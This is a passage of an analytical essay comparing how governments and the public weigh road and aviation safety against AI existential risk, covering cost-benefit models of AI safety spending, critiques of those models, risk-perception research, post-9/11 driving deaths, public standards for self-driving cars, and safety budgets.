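Even this figure is a projection. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency proposed in November 2026 to move the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 because current systems had struggled in tests at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. If carmakers waited until the deadline to comply, exempting two years of new cars would lead to about 720 more deaths, which the department would value at about $10 billion. If the technology isn't ready, the original estimate was too optimistic. Either way, analysts can later compare crashes in cars with and without the new brakes.

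Spending $1 billion on such a measure saves about 1,500 equivalent lives at $680,000 each. If we count everyone alive, $1 billion of AI safety research would match that by reducing the chance of extinction by about 1 in 5.5 million. If we count only Americans, as US road rules do, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 230,000.

Nobody has measured whether any research project has achieved those reductions, though they sound easy. Researchers can measure whether a technique makes a model break fewer rules in a test, but not how much it changes the chance of a catastrophe. The technique could even raise that chance if a company releases a model sooner or gives it more freedom because it seems safer.

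Each extra dollar also reduces risk by less as spending grows. In Shulman and Thornley's example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an escape, and early detection would halve the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point. After a government has paid for one, the other removes only a quarter of a point, at the same price. This favours spending on neglected problems, but only if somebody has found a measure that works.

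### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by staying at home. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the yearly US GDP per person of about $85,000.

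His model turns this into a budget. People divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. In the central case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Half of it can't be removed at any price. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, a second year's GDP removes half of what then remains, and so on. If x is the total spending in years of GDP, the risk is

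0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^x

Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best level is 8.3% of GDP. If people also care about a future generation as large as the present one, the best level is 29.5%.

Jones was unsure of these inputs, so he ran ten million simulations with random values for them, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in a third of them, where the risk was very small or very hard to reduce. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", but said it was far more than anyone was spending.

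The 15.8% doesn't fit Jones's own value of life, however. Over ten years it adds up to nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It would cut each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The working paper seems to measure the value of a life in years of income but the cost of spending in ten-year periods, which makes the spending look ten times cheaper than it is. With matching units, the best level of spending in the central case is zero, because even the first dollars reduce the risk too little to justify their cost. Spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above roughly 2.4%.

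Jones's simpler estimate is more defensible. He assumes that if everyone spent 1% more on reducing the risk, it would fall by at least 0.01%, and gets 1.8% of GDP a year. Spread over ten years, that becomes about 0.18%, or some $56 billion a year. But he chose the 0.01% because it seemed plausible, and a figure ten times smaller would make the budget ten times smaller. In the abstract of the published book chapter, he repeated the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP can usually be justified.

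### Shulman and Thornley's list of measures

Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of specific measures instead of assuming a formula for how spending reduces risk. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They calculate a combined risk of about 17% over the next hundred years, or 1.85% a decade, from Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Each American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, which they estimate is about ten times the risk of dying in a car crash. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI alone would be about five times the car-crash risk.

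Their measures include developing better protective equipment, monitoring waste water for new diseases, checking that countries keep to nuclear agreements, and funding AI safety research. They estimate that all the measures together would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an average of 181,500 lives in the United States.

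Shulman and Thornley then deliberately choose assumptions that make the test hard to pass. They use the Transportation Department's lowest value of a statistical life at the time, $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Governments discount future benefits, and at the highest standard rate, 7% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With today's value of $14.2 million per life, it would be about $1.3 trillion. Their own best guess is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and with less severe assumptions they get benefits of more than 20 times the cost.

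The whole calculation depends on the estimate of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may be true, but it is a judgement, and they offer no trial or record that could confirm it.

The argument is also stronger for pandemics than for AI. The listed costs total about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. The case for the pandemic measures can rest on past events rather than a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Reducing their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more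 than the measures cost.

There is no such record for AI. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety would be worth spending if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe within the decade by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate would probably find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but it would be impossible if the whole risk were only 1 in a million.

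### Invented probabilities

Anyone can make a project look better than road safety by claiming that it prevents a big enough disaster. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. If we count only people alive now, it saves about eight lives on average. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates that the Earth could support at least 10 quadrillion future lives. If we count those, the same project saves 10 million on average, more than almost any road measure could. But no observation could show whether the true chance was one in a billion or one in a trillion.

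Shulman and Thornley want governments to avoid this kind of calculation. They argue that a policy based on future generations would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They also think it would achieve little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective measures are already worthwhile for people alive now.

Leaving out future people doesn't remove the problem entirely. Even if the risk of catastrophe is 1%, the chance that a particular sum prevents it can be tiny. If $400 billion removes 0.1 points of risk, $1 million removes about 1 in 400 million. A single road sign will probably never save anyone either, but a government puts up thousands of them and can see whether deaths fall. It can't check spending on AI risk this way, because an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't.

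Guesses also distort comparisons. Suppose a government ranks 20 projects that all save the same number of lives per dollar. Estimates for the ten road projects are wrong by up to a fifth, and estimates for the ten AI projects by up to a hundredfold in either direction. An AI project will almost certainly rank first because its estimate is the most exaggerated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The usual remedy is to adjust uncertain estimates towards the results of similar projects, but AI safety has few similar projects with known results.

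Supporters of the calculations reply that a government that spends nothing is also relying on a guess. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, refusing to spend $10 billion on AI safety makes sense only if the money would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 65,000. This is a fair reply and a useful way to make sceptics state their view, but it doesn't show that the supporters' guess is better.

### Other rules for deciding

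Some decision theorists think that people who can't say whether a probability is nearer 1% or 0.001% shouldn't multiply it by the size of the harm. They prefer to imagine many possible futures and choose a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. RAND's study of when to allow driverless cars similarly compared policies across hundreds of futures. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have defended a rule of this kind for long-term policy.

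In a future where AI turns out to be harmless, spending 8% of GDP on safety would waste about $2.5 trillion a year. Spending $10 billion on investigating incidents and monitoring AI agents would waste far less, and it would help in any future where agents do nothing worse than break into companies. This rule therefore tends to favour modest spending that a government can increase if the evidence gets worse. Its weakness is that the result depends on which futures somebody chooses to include. The rule will never favour much protection against extinction if the list leaves it out, and no policy will do well in every future if the list includes every disaster anyone can imagine.

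A stricter rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, however unlikely that case is. This rule would support halting AI development if the worst case is an AI that kills everyone, but continuing it if the worst case is a plague that only better AI could stop.

### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, has made the most detailed criticisms of the mathematics behind spending on existential risk. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) argues that people who think the risk is high have less reason to value reducing it than they suppose. If humanity has a 20% chance of extinction every century, it can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Halving the risk in this century alone raises the average to 4.5. If the risk is 1% a century, the average is 99 centuries, and halving this century's risk again adds half a century. Even eliminating this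 century's risk would add only one century, because the risks of later centuries would remain.

*Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* objects to calculations based on reducing the total risk over all future time. Bostrom calculated that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point would have enormous value. But for humanity to have even a millionth of a percentage point chance of surviving a billion years, the risk per century would have to average less than about two in a million over those ten million centuries. Ord estimates the risk from AI this century at 10%. Safety research today could hardly guarantee such low risk for so long.

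The main reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which better technology or settlements in space will make extinction very unlikely. If so, the value of surviving this century would include the value of a vast number of later ones. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall soon and very far, then stay low, and he thinks the arguments that this will happen are weak. The main reply is also hard to reconcile with the idea that new technology makes the present so dangerous.

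These criticisms do little to weaken the arguments of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley, who can make their case without counting future generations. Thorstad's doubts about AI itself matter more to those arguments. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that runaway self-improvement is unlikely, partly because good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. If he is right, one of the main routes to catastrophe is much less likely than Ord and many AI researchers assume. A lower risk could reverse the conclusion. Even without the correction for units, the best amount to spend by Jones's calculation falls to zero when the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

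### Many deaths or one disaster

At the 2025 rate, road crashes would take about 7,000 years to kill 8.2 billion people. Counting only expected deaths makes that equal to an event that killed everyone in a day. But during those 7,000 years people would go on having children, teaching them and making the roads safer, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to recover.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation, while the second would destroy its entire future.

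Ordinary people's views on this depend on how researchers ask the question. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose future life would be much better than life today. Some philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion because people who are never born can't be worse off for it. They think the second war is worse mainly because it kills the last 1%.

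The argument also applies only to disasters from which societies could not recover. Covid killed more than seven million people, about six times a year's road deaths, and societies recovered. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the threshold in many forecasts, would still leave more than seven billion survivors. Only extinction or a permanent loss of control would make recovery impossible, and forecasters know least about how likely those are.

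Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could decide how much to spend on protecting the future by asking what citizens would pay for it. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. Refuges would save very few of the people alive today, so they would rank low in a comparison based on expected deaths. They would also be of little use against an AI system that could find them.

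## Why people accept some risks and fear others

Calculations of expected deaths count every death equally, whether it comes from a car crash or an AI catastrophe. Most people also care about how the deaths would happen, who chose to take the risk and whether anyone could have prevented them.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use the risks people already tolerate to estimate how much risk they find acceptable. He compared deaths per hour of exposure and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from things they don't choose, such as the electricity supply. His method assumes that people know the risks they live with and could avoid them, which is often false.

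*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises research in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards. The scales included whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it, whether science understands it and whether it could kill many people at once. Some scores rose and fell together; hazards rated as hard to control, for example, usually also scored high for catastrophic potential. Slovic's team used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines each group of related scales into a single dimension, and found that two dimensions captured most of the pattern.

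The first dimension, dread, combines terror, lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Hazards score high on the second, unfamiliarity, when they are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. Car accidents and commercial flying both rated as familiar, though flying has more of the features of dread, since passengers can't control the aircraft and a crash can kill hundreds. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity mattered much less to these judgments.

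People may accept a risk even though they know it is high. Slovic's team asked experts and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members put nuclear power first and motor vehicles second, while the experts put motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th. Both groups put commercial flying near the middle. The League members seem to have understood that cars are dangerous, and they disagreed with the experts mostly about nuclear power. The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths, while the League members also considered how bad a disaster could be.

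### How people rate AI

Recent studies of AI borrow Slovic's approach but mostly have people rate risk, benefit, likelihood and impact instead of his original scales. AI's place on his two dimensions is therefore partly a guess. A system that might escape human control would presumably score high on both, because it is new, hard to understand and potentially catastrophic. A chatbot used every day to write emails would presumably score much lower.

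*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports the same gap for AI, with academic experts seeing less risk than the general public. In judging the overall value of a use of AI, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and experts gave it about a third as much. As with nuclear power, the experts may know more, but AI researchers also have careers invested in the technology.

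People distinguish between AI risks. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey in which American voters and AI experts rated the likelihood and the impact of 18 AI dangers separately. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as financial instability or loss of privacy, but would do much more damage. People overcome by dread would probably not separate likelihood from damage so consistently.

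*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted adults into groups by their attitudes to AI and compared the groups' views on road safety where they lived. The group least concerned about AI also rated local driving problems as least severe. The study's explanation is that some people are more sensitive to risk in general, which seems plausible, though a survey taken at one time can't show cause. The group most sceptical of AI as a driver was only moderately concerned about AI, rather than the most alarmed, so general alarm about the technology doesn't simply carry over to each use of it.

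### Driving instead of flying after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. Gigerenzer (2006) estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that this led to about 1,595 additional deaths on American roads over the next 12 months, six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. He calls unlikely events that kill many people at once, such as the hijackings, dread risks.

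Gigerenzer's argument has three steps. First, air travel fell after the September 11 attacks, by 20% in October 2001, 17% in November and 12% in December compared with the same months of 2000. Second, driving grew faster. Americans drove 0.9% more than a year earlier in the eight months before the attacks, and 2.8% more in the last three months of 2001. The increase was largest, at 5.2%, on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys. Third, fatal crashes rose. Gigerenzer compared each month with the average for that month in 1996 to 2000, plus nine crashes because early 2001 had been running slightly above the average. All 12 months from October 2001 were higher than expected, by a total of 1,505 fatal crashes. He multiplied this total by 1.06, the average number of deaths per fatal crash, to estimate the additional deaths.

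Other researchers have disputed every part of this except the fall in flying. Gigerenzer's earlier paper, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, estimated 353 extra deaths in the first three months. Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, used the trend from earlier in 2001 and got 1,018 for the same three months. But they found that most of the extra deaths happened on local roads, whereas people who drive long distances instead of flying travel mostly on highways. Pedestrians and cyclists also made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths.

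Su, Tran, Wirtz and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, found no statistically significant national increase in driving or traffic deaths after the September 11 attacks. Driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004, so growth of nearly 3% in late 2001 was normal. They found more deaths in the Northeast, where most of the attacks took place, and more fatal accidents involving an alcohol or drug citation. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

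Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 with state-by-state figures. According to *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019), the reply showed that monthly driving per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the previous five years. Driving increased most in states with many miles of highway per inhabitant, and closeness to New York mattered less. This pattern supports the idea that people drove more where driving was a practical alternative to flying, and stress alone does not easily explain it.

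Even so, the switch from flying to driving is probably too small to explain all the deaths. US airlines carried passengers roughly 40 billion miles a month on domestic flights in 2000, and the falls in air travel would come to about 20 billion passenger miles over the three months. Suppose people had driven all of those miles, with one and a half people in each car and the death rate of the time, about 1.5 per 100 million vehicle miles. About 200 more people would have died, which is well below 353 and only about a fifth of 1,018. Some people who gave up flying also stayed at home instead of driving. Driving long distances when tired could be more dangerous than average, but it would have to be much more dangerous to close the gap.

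The claim that driving returned to normal after a year also has a problem. Gigerenzer reports that growth fell to 0.5% between October 2002 and March 2003, but he was comparing those months with the previous winter, when driving was already unusually high. People were therefore still driving as much as they had that winter, while fatal crashes had fallen back to their old level. If extra driving had caused the crashes, they should have stayed high too.

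Studies of later attacks found weaker effects. After bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found no increase in driving or road deaths. In London, after the bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found that people made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than past trends predicted, and cycled 10.6% more on the main roads they studied. About 214 more cyclists than expected were killed or injured in the second half of the year, an increase of 15.4%. Car casualties did not rise. Few Londoners could easily drive to work in the centre, where parking was scarce and drivers paid a charge, but many could cycle.

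There is good evidence that avoiding a feared risk can expose people to a more ordinary one, and this is still the best-documented case. The toll of 1,595 deaths is much less certain, and some of those deaths probably had other causes.

### How safe a driverless car must be

In July 2026, GHSA's Jonathan Adkins complained that people expect driverless cars "to be flawless" and argued for a standard of "progress, not perfection". Experiments partly support him.

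Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Some were told how often self-driving cars would kill people, others how often human drivers would, and each said whether they would accept that risk. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. For half the participants to find the risk broadly acceptable, it had to be about a hundred times lower than the current risk on the roads.

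Waymo's cars have roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would just about meet the lower standard. Nobody could show in advance that a car met the higher standard, a hundredth of the American death rate, because a fleet would have to drive about 27 billion miles without a death. That is a hundred times as far as Waymo has driven.

But flying is also roughly a hundred times safer per mile than driving. People may want driverless cars to be as safe as airliners because in both cases they hand control to a company. If so, the demand has less to do with machines than Adkins's complaint implies. The survey compared self-driving cars only with human-driven cars, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

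Drivers' high opinions of their own driving also raise the standard they set for self-driving cars. In Svenson's *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981), 88% of a small group of American students thought they were safer than the group's median driver. Someone who thinks that will see no benefit in a car that is only slightly safer than average. After three studies with 4,566 participants in total, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan concluded in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021) that this overconfidence and a distrust of algorithms make people reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars are extremely safe, and that both biases are hard to change. Part of the demand is reasonable because sober drivers are safer than average, but they are not four or five times safer.

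These are all answers to hypothetical questions. People who say they would accept only a nearly perfect self-driving car might still ride in one if it were cheap and arrived quickly, and thousands of people now ride in Waymo's cars every day.

### Who takes the blame

When a person and a machine share the driving and both make mistakes, people tend to blame the machine less. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. Each driver could be a person or a machine, and one drove while the other could step in to correct a mistake. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. If both did, for example when the car steered towards the pedestrian and the person failed to intervene,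 they blamed the machine less than the person.

Awad and colleagues found that participants blamed the driver more than the car when both made mistakes, as often happens in crashes involving partial automation. In the Tempe crash, where the software and the operator both failed, prosecutors charged only the operator. The researchers warn that juries may be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggest that national rules would regulate it better than lawsuits. Participants had a defensible reason for blaming the driver, whose job was to step in. But experiments show that people supervise a machine badly when it seems reliable, and companies know this.

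Other experiments, however, found that people judge crashes more harshly when automated cars are involved. *Machines versus Humans* (Liu, Du and Xu, 2019) reported five experiments with 1,267 participants, who judged a crash involving a self-driving car to be more severe than the same crash involving a human driver, even when the car had not caused it. *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for comparable mistakes, however difficult the situation.

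Much of the conflict arises because the studies asked different questions. People blamed the machine less when a person in the same car had also made a mistake, but a driverless car has no driver to share the blame. Some of the disagreement is real, though, because Franklin and colleagues found extra blame for machines that made the only mistake, and Awad and colleagues did not. If both patterns hold outside experiments, the public will be too forgiving of driver assistance and too hard on driverless cars, even though the evidence that driverless cars are safe is much better.

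### Messages about extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that the prospect of extinction did not move people most, which suggests that fear of AI does not come mainly from dread. The study tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

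Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. The University of Zurich also reported that most people worry more about AI's immediate risks than about a future threat to humanity.

The method forces people to choose between messages, so it shows only their relative strength, and a message that comes last can still persuade many people. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a better-written warning about extinction might have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications, and they want campaigns about everyday harms to lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They acknowledge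 that such campaigns could instead end with superficial measures, such as age limits on chatbots. They ran the test almost a year before the warnings and break-ins of 2026, and those events may have changed what people find believable.

People can be concerned about a risk without being willing to act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but AI ranks low when people list the most important problems. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations on messages about AI.

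People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This should make them overestimate the risk of plane crashes, which they see on the news, and underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as one caused by advanced AI. But dread should make them overestimate the risk of such a catastrophe. Psychology alone can't establish which effect is stronger, so it doesn't show that people fear advanced AI too much.

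### Whether fear of AI is only dread

Explaining why people fear something doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Some of the features that make a risk feel dreadful or unfamiliar also matter in a calm comparison of two risks.

Evidence about unfamiliar risks is often poor, so people can learn much more from an accident with a new technology than from one with an old technology. Slovic makes this point about nuclear power, where a small accident can be a warning that experts have misunderstood the system. Uber's test cars had driven only about three million miles when one killed the woman in Tempe. At the human death rate, the chance of any death over that distance would have been about 3%. A sharp public reaction to her death was therefore reasonable, while one more death among the tens of thousands that human drivers cause each year reveals almost nothing new.

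The two risks also differ in consent, although that doesn't make a disaster more likely. Drivers choose to drive and get the benefit of the journey. Nobody outside a few AI companies chose to run whatever risk their most capable systems carry, and a catastrophe would also harm people who never use AI. But the risk from driving isn't fully voluntary either, since many people have no other way to get to work and pedestrians don't choose how fast others drive past them. Consent is a good reason to give the public a say in both risks, rather than to ignore one of them.

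Control is the most complicated of these features. A driver can slow down in the rain, but feeling in control is not the same as being safe. Gigerenzer points out that passengers in a car have little control and usually feel little fear. Researchers disagree mainly about whether people could correct or stop an advanced AI system. People who fear AI because it might be uncontrollable may be wrong about the facts, but they are worried about the right question.

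Dread is a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is. Slovic's participants gave high scores to hazards that could kill many people, however rarely that happened. Ratings of AI are only slightly more helpful. In the German survey behind *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people's overall judgement of a possible AI development depended mostly on its perceived benefits and, to a lesser extent, risks. Its perceived likelihood made no significant difference. People were judging whether each development would be good or bad, which shouldn't depend on whether it will happen, so this result doesn't show that they ignore probability.

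Fear does the most damage when it leads people to choose a more dangerous alternative. Someone who drives home exhausted because they find driverless taxis unsettling is making the same mistake, on a smaller scale, as the travellers who drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks in 2001. But someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction can support tighter controls on AI laboratories without driving any more than before.

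## Where attention and money go, and whether one concern displaces the other

A person can fear AI and still drive carefully, but a government can't spend the same dollar on both AI safety and road safety. Legislators' time and front-page space are also limited. The claim that one concern distracts from the other is most plausible where money or attention is limited, so this section starts with budgets.

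### What each concern gets

*Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the agency's funding for fiscal year 2026 at $1.60 billion. Most of it goes to states as grants, for example for police patrols against drunk driving. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026) gives $1.45 billion for the same year, apparently because it leaves out a $151 million transfer from the federal highway agency that NHTSA includes.

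The FAA has $1.80 billion for overseeing and certifying aviation safety, within an operations budget of $13.7 billion that mostly pays for air traffic control. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $145 million for investigating accidents in every mode of transport, including more than 1,300 new cases a year in the United States.

Figures for AI safety are much rougher. The UK AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, about $88 million. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) that Open Philanthropy, probably the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $46 million on AI safety that year.

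The leading AI companies don't publish comparable figures for safety. If they had 1,000 people in total working on it, at $1 million a year each for pay and computing, they would spend $1 billion a year. That is a guess, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. For scale, Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted $252 billion of corporate investment in AI worldwide in 2024, including mergers and acquisitions.

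| Spending | Year | Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US road safety agency | Fiscal 2026 | $1.60 billion | NHTSA | Grants to states, vehicle safety, research, staff |
| US aviation safety oversight | Fiscal 2026 | $1.80 billion | FAA | Certification and inspection, not air traffic control |
| US accident investigator | Fiscal 2026 | $145 million | NTSB | Investigations in all modes of transport |
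| UK AI institute | Yearly | About $88 million | AI Security Institute | Testing and research on AI risks |
| US AI institute | 2024 | Up to $10 million | Congress | Money to set up the institute |
| Largest AI safety charity | 2023 | About $46 million (estimate) | McAleese | One funder's grants |
| AI companies' safety work | Yearly | Perhaps $1 billion (guess) | Assumption above | 1,000 staff at $1 million each |
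| AI investment | 2024 | $252 billion | *AI Index Report 2025* | Corporate investment worldwide, all purposes |

These rows aren't strictly comparable. They cover different years and countries, and the transport rows leave out most spending on transport safety. Carmakers pay for airbags and crash tests, and highway budgets largely pay for barriers and safer junctions. The Federal Highway Administration alone had $75 billion in 2026. But NHTSA's total includes work on fuel economy rules, which has little to do with crashes.

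The AI rows have a different problem because "safety" can mean preventing a takeover or stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice. Some of the money therefore goes to present harms. The rows also use one charity to represent all charities.

The four AI safety rows add up to about $1.1 billion, less than 0.5% of AI investment. Even if the true total were ten times larger, it would be under 5%. About $144 million of the $1.1 billion is public and charitable money, roughly the budget of the NTSB, and the rest is a guess at company spending.

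That $144 million is also the most that road safety could have lost to AI safety through these budgets. If all of it would otherwise have paid for measures as cost-effective as automatic emergency braking, at the government's higher estimate of $680,000 per equivalent life, it would have saved about 210 equivalent lives a year. This probably overstates the loss, since neither a charity worried about extinction nor the British government is likely to pay for brakes in American cars.

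Spending in the transport rows doesn't follow the number of deaths either. The FAA spends more on safety oversight than NHTSA spends on everything, although American roads killed about 95 times as many people in 2025 as scheduled airlines did worldwide. This doesn't prove that the money is badly divided, because strict oversight is one reason so few people die in airliners.

### Why the division looks as it does

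Transport safety has dedicated funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, taxes on passenger tickets, air cargo and aviation fuel pay for most of the FAA's work. Road users pay fuel taxes into a highway fund, which provided about three-quarters of NHTSA's 2026 budget. These taxes raise more when people fly or drive more. AI companies pay no such tax, so an AI institute has to keep asking for general public money.

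The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress created in 1967 and made independent of the transport department in 1974, has issued more than 15,000 safety recommendations. Insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, because they pay for crashes and save money when there are fewer of them. AI risk has no insurer-funded institute of similar standing. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from company policies. Insurers that exclude those claims would have little reason to pay for research on AI risk.

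Established funding for accident safety can still fall. NHTSA had the equivalent of 782 full-time staff in 2025 and 590 in 2026, and the administration's request for 2027 would cut its budget to $1.29 billion. A five-year infrastructure law that had topped up the agency's budget was expiring, and the administration was shrinking the federal workforce. Fear of AI catastrophe seems to have played no part. The NTSB, under a hiring freeze, also shrank, from 445 employees in 2024 to 416 a year later.

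Enthusiasm for automation probably affects NHTSA's priorities more than fear of AI does. The agency's 2027 plans include removing regulatory barriers to automated vehicles and "streamlining crash reporting requirements" for driver assistance and driverless systems. In March 2026, the NTSB had asked for more crash recording. Streamlining may only reduce duplicate reports, which would be welcome because the insurers' researchers had to remove so many. If it means fewer crashes are reported, people will know less about a danger that is already killing drivers.

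Companies and politicians have interests on both sides of the argument about AI. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday attracts investment and lets technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* the same year that too much of the research behind AI policy comes from company laboratories or from academics who depend on industry money.

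But AI company executives make the distraction claim too. Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could draw attention away from immediate problems. Meta gives away many of its models, so it had an interest in opposing rules on releasing powerful ones. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has also argued against focusing on extinction.

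Campaign money is similarly divided. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safety rules. Rejecting an argument because a company gains from it would therefore mean rejecting both sides' arguments.

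### What makes the news

Editors choose stories partly because they are unusual, which favours air crashes over road deaths. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted front-page stories in *The New York Times* over a year in the late 1980s. He found 138 stories for every 1,000 deaths on commercial jets and 0.08 for every 1,000 deaths in cars. Commercial jets had about 1,700 times as many front-page stories per death as cars.

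After a plane crash that kills 100 people, legislators hold hearings, while the deaths of the 100 people killed on American roads on an average day get at most local news coverage. This difference in attention can put pressure on regulators without anyone intending it, and may partly explain why aviation oversight gets so much money.

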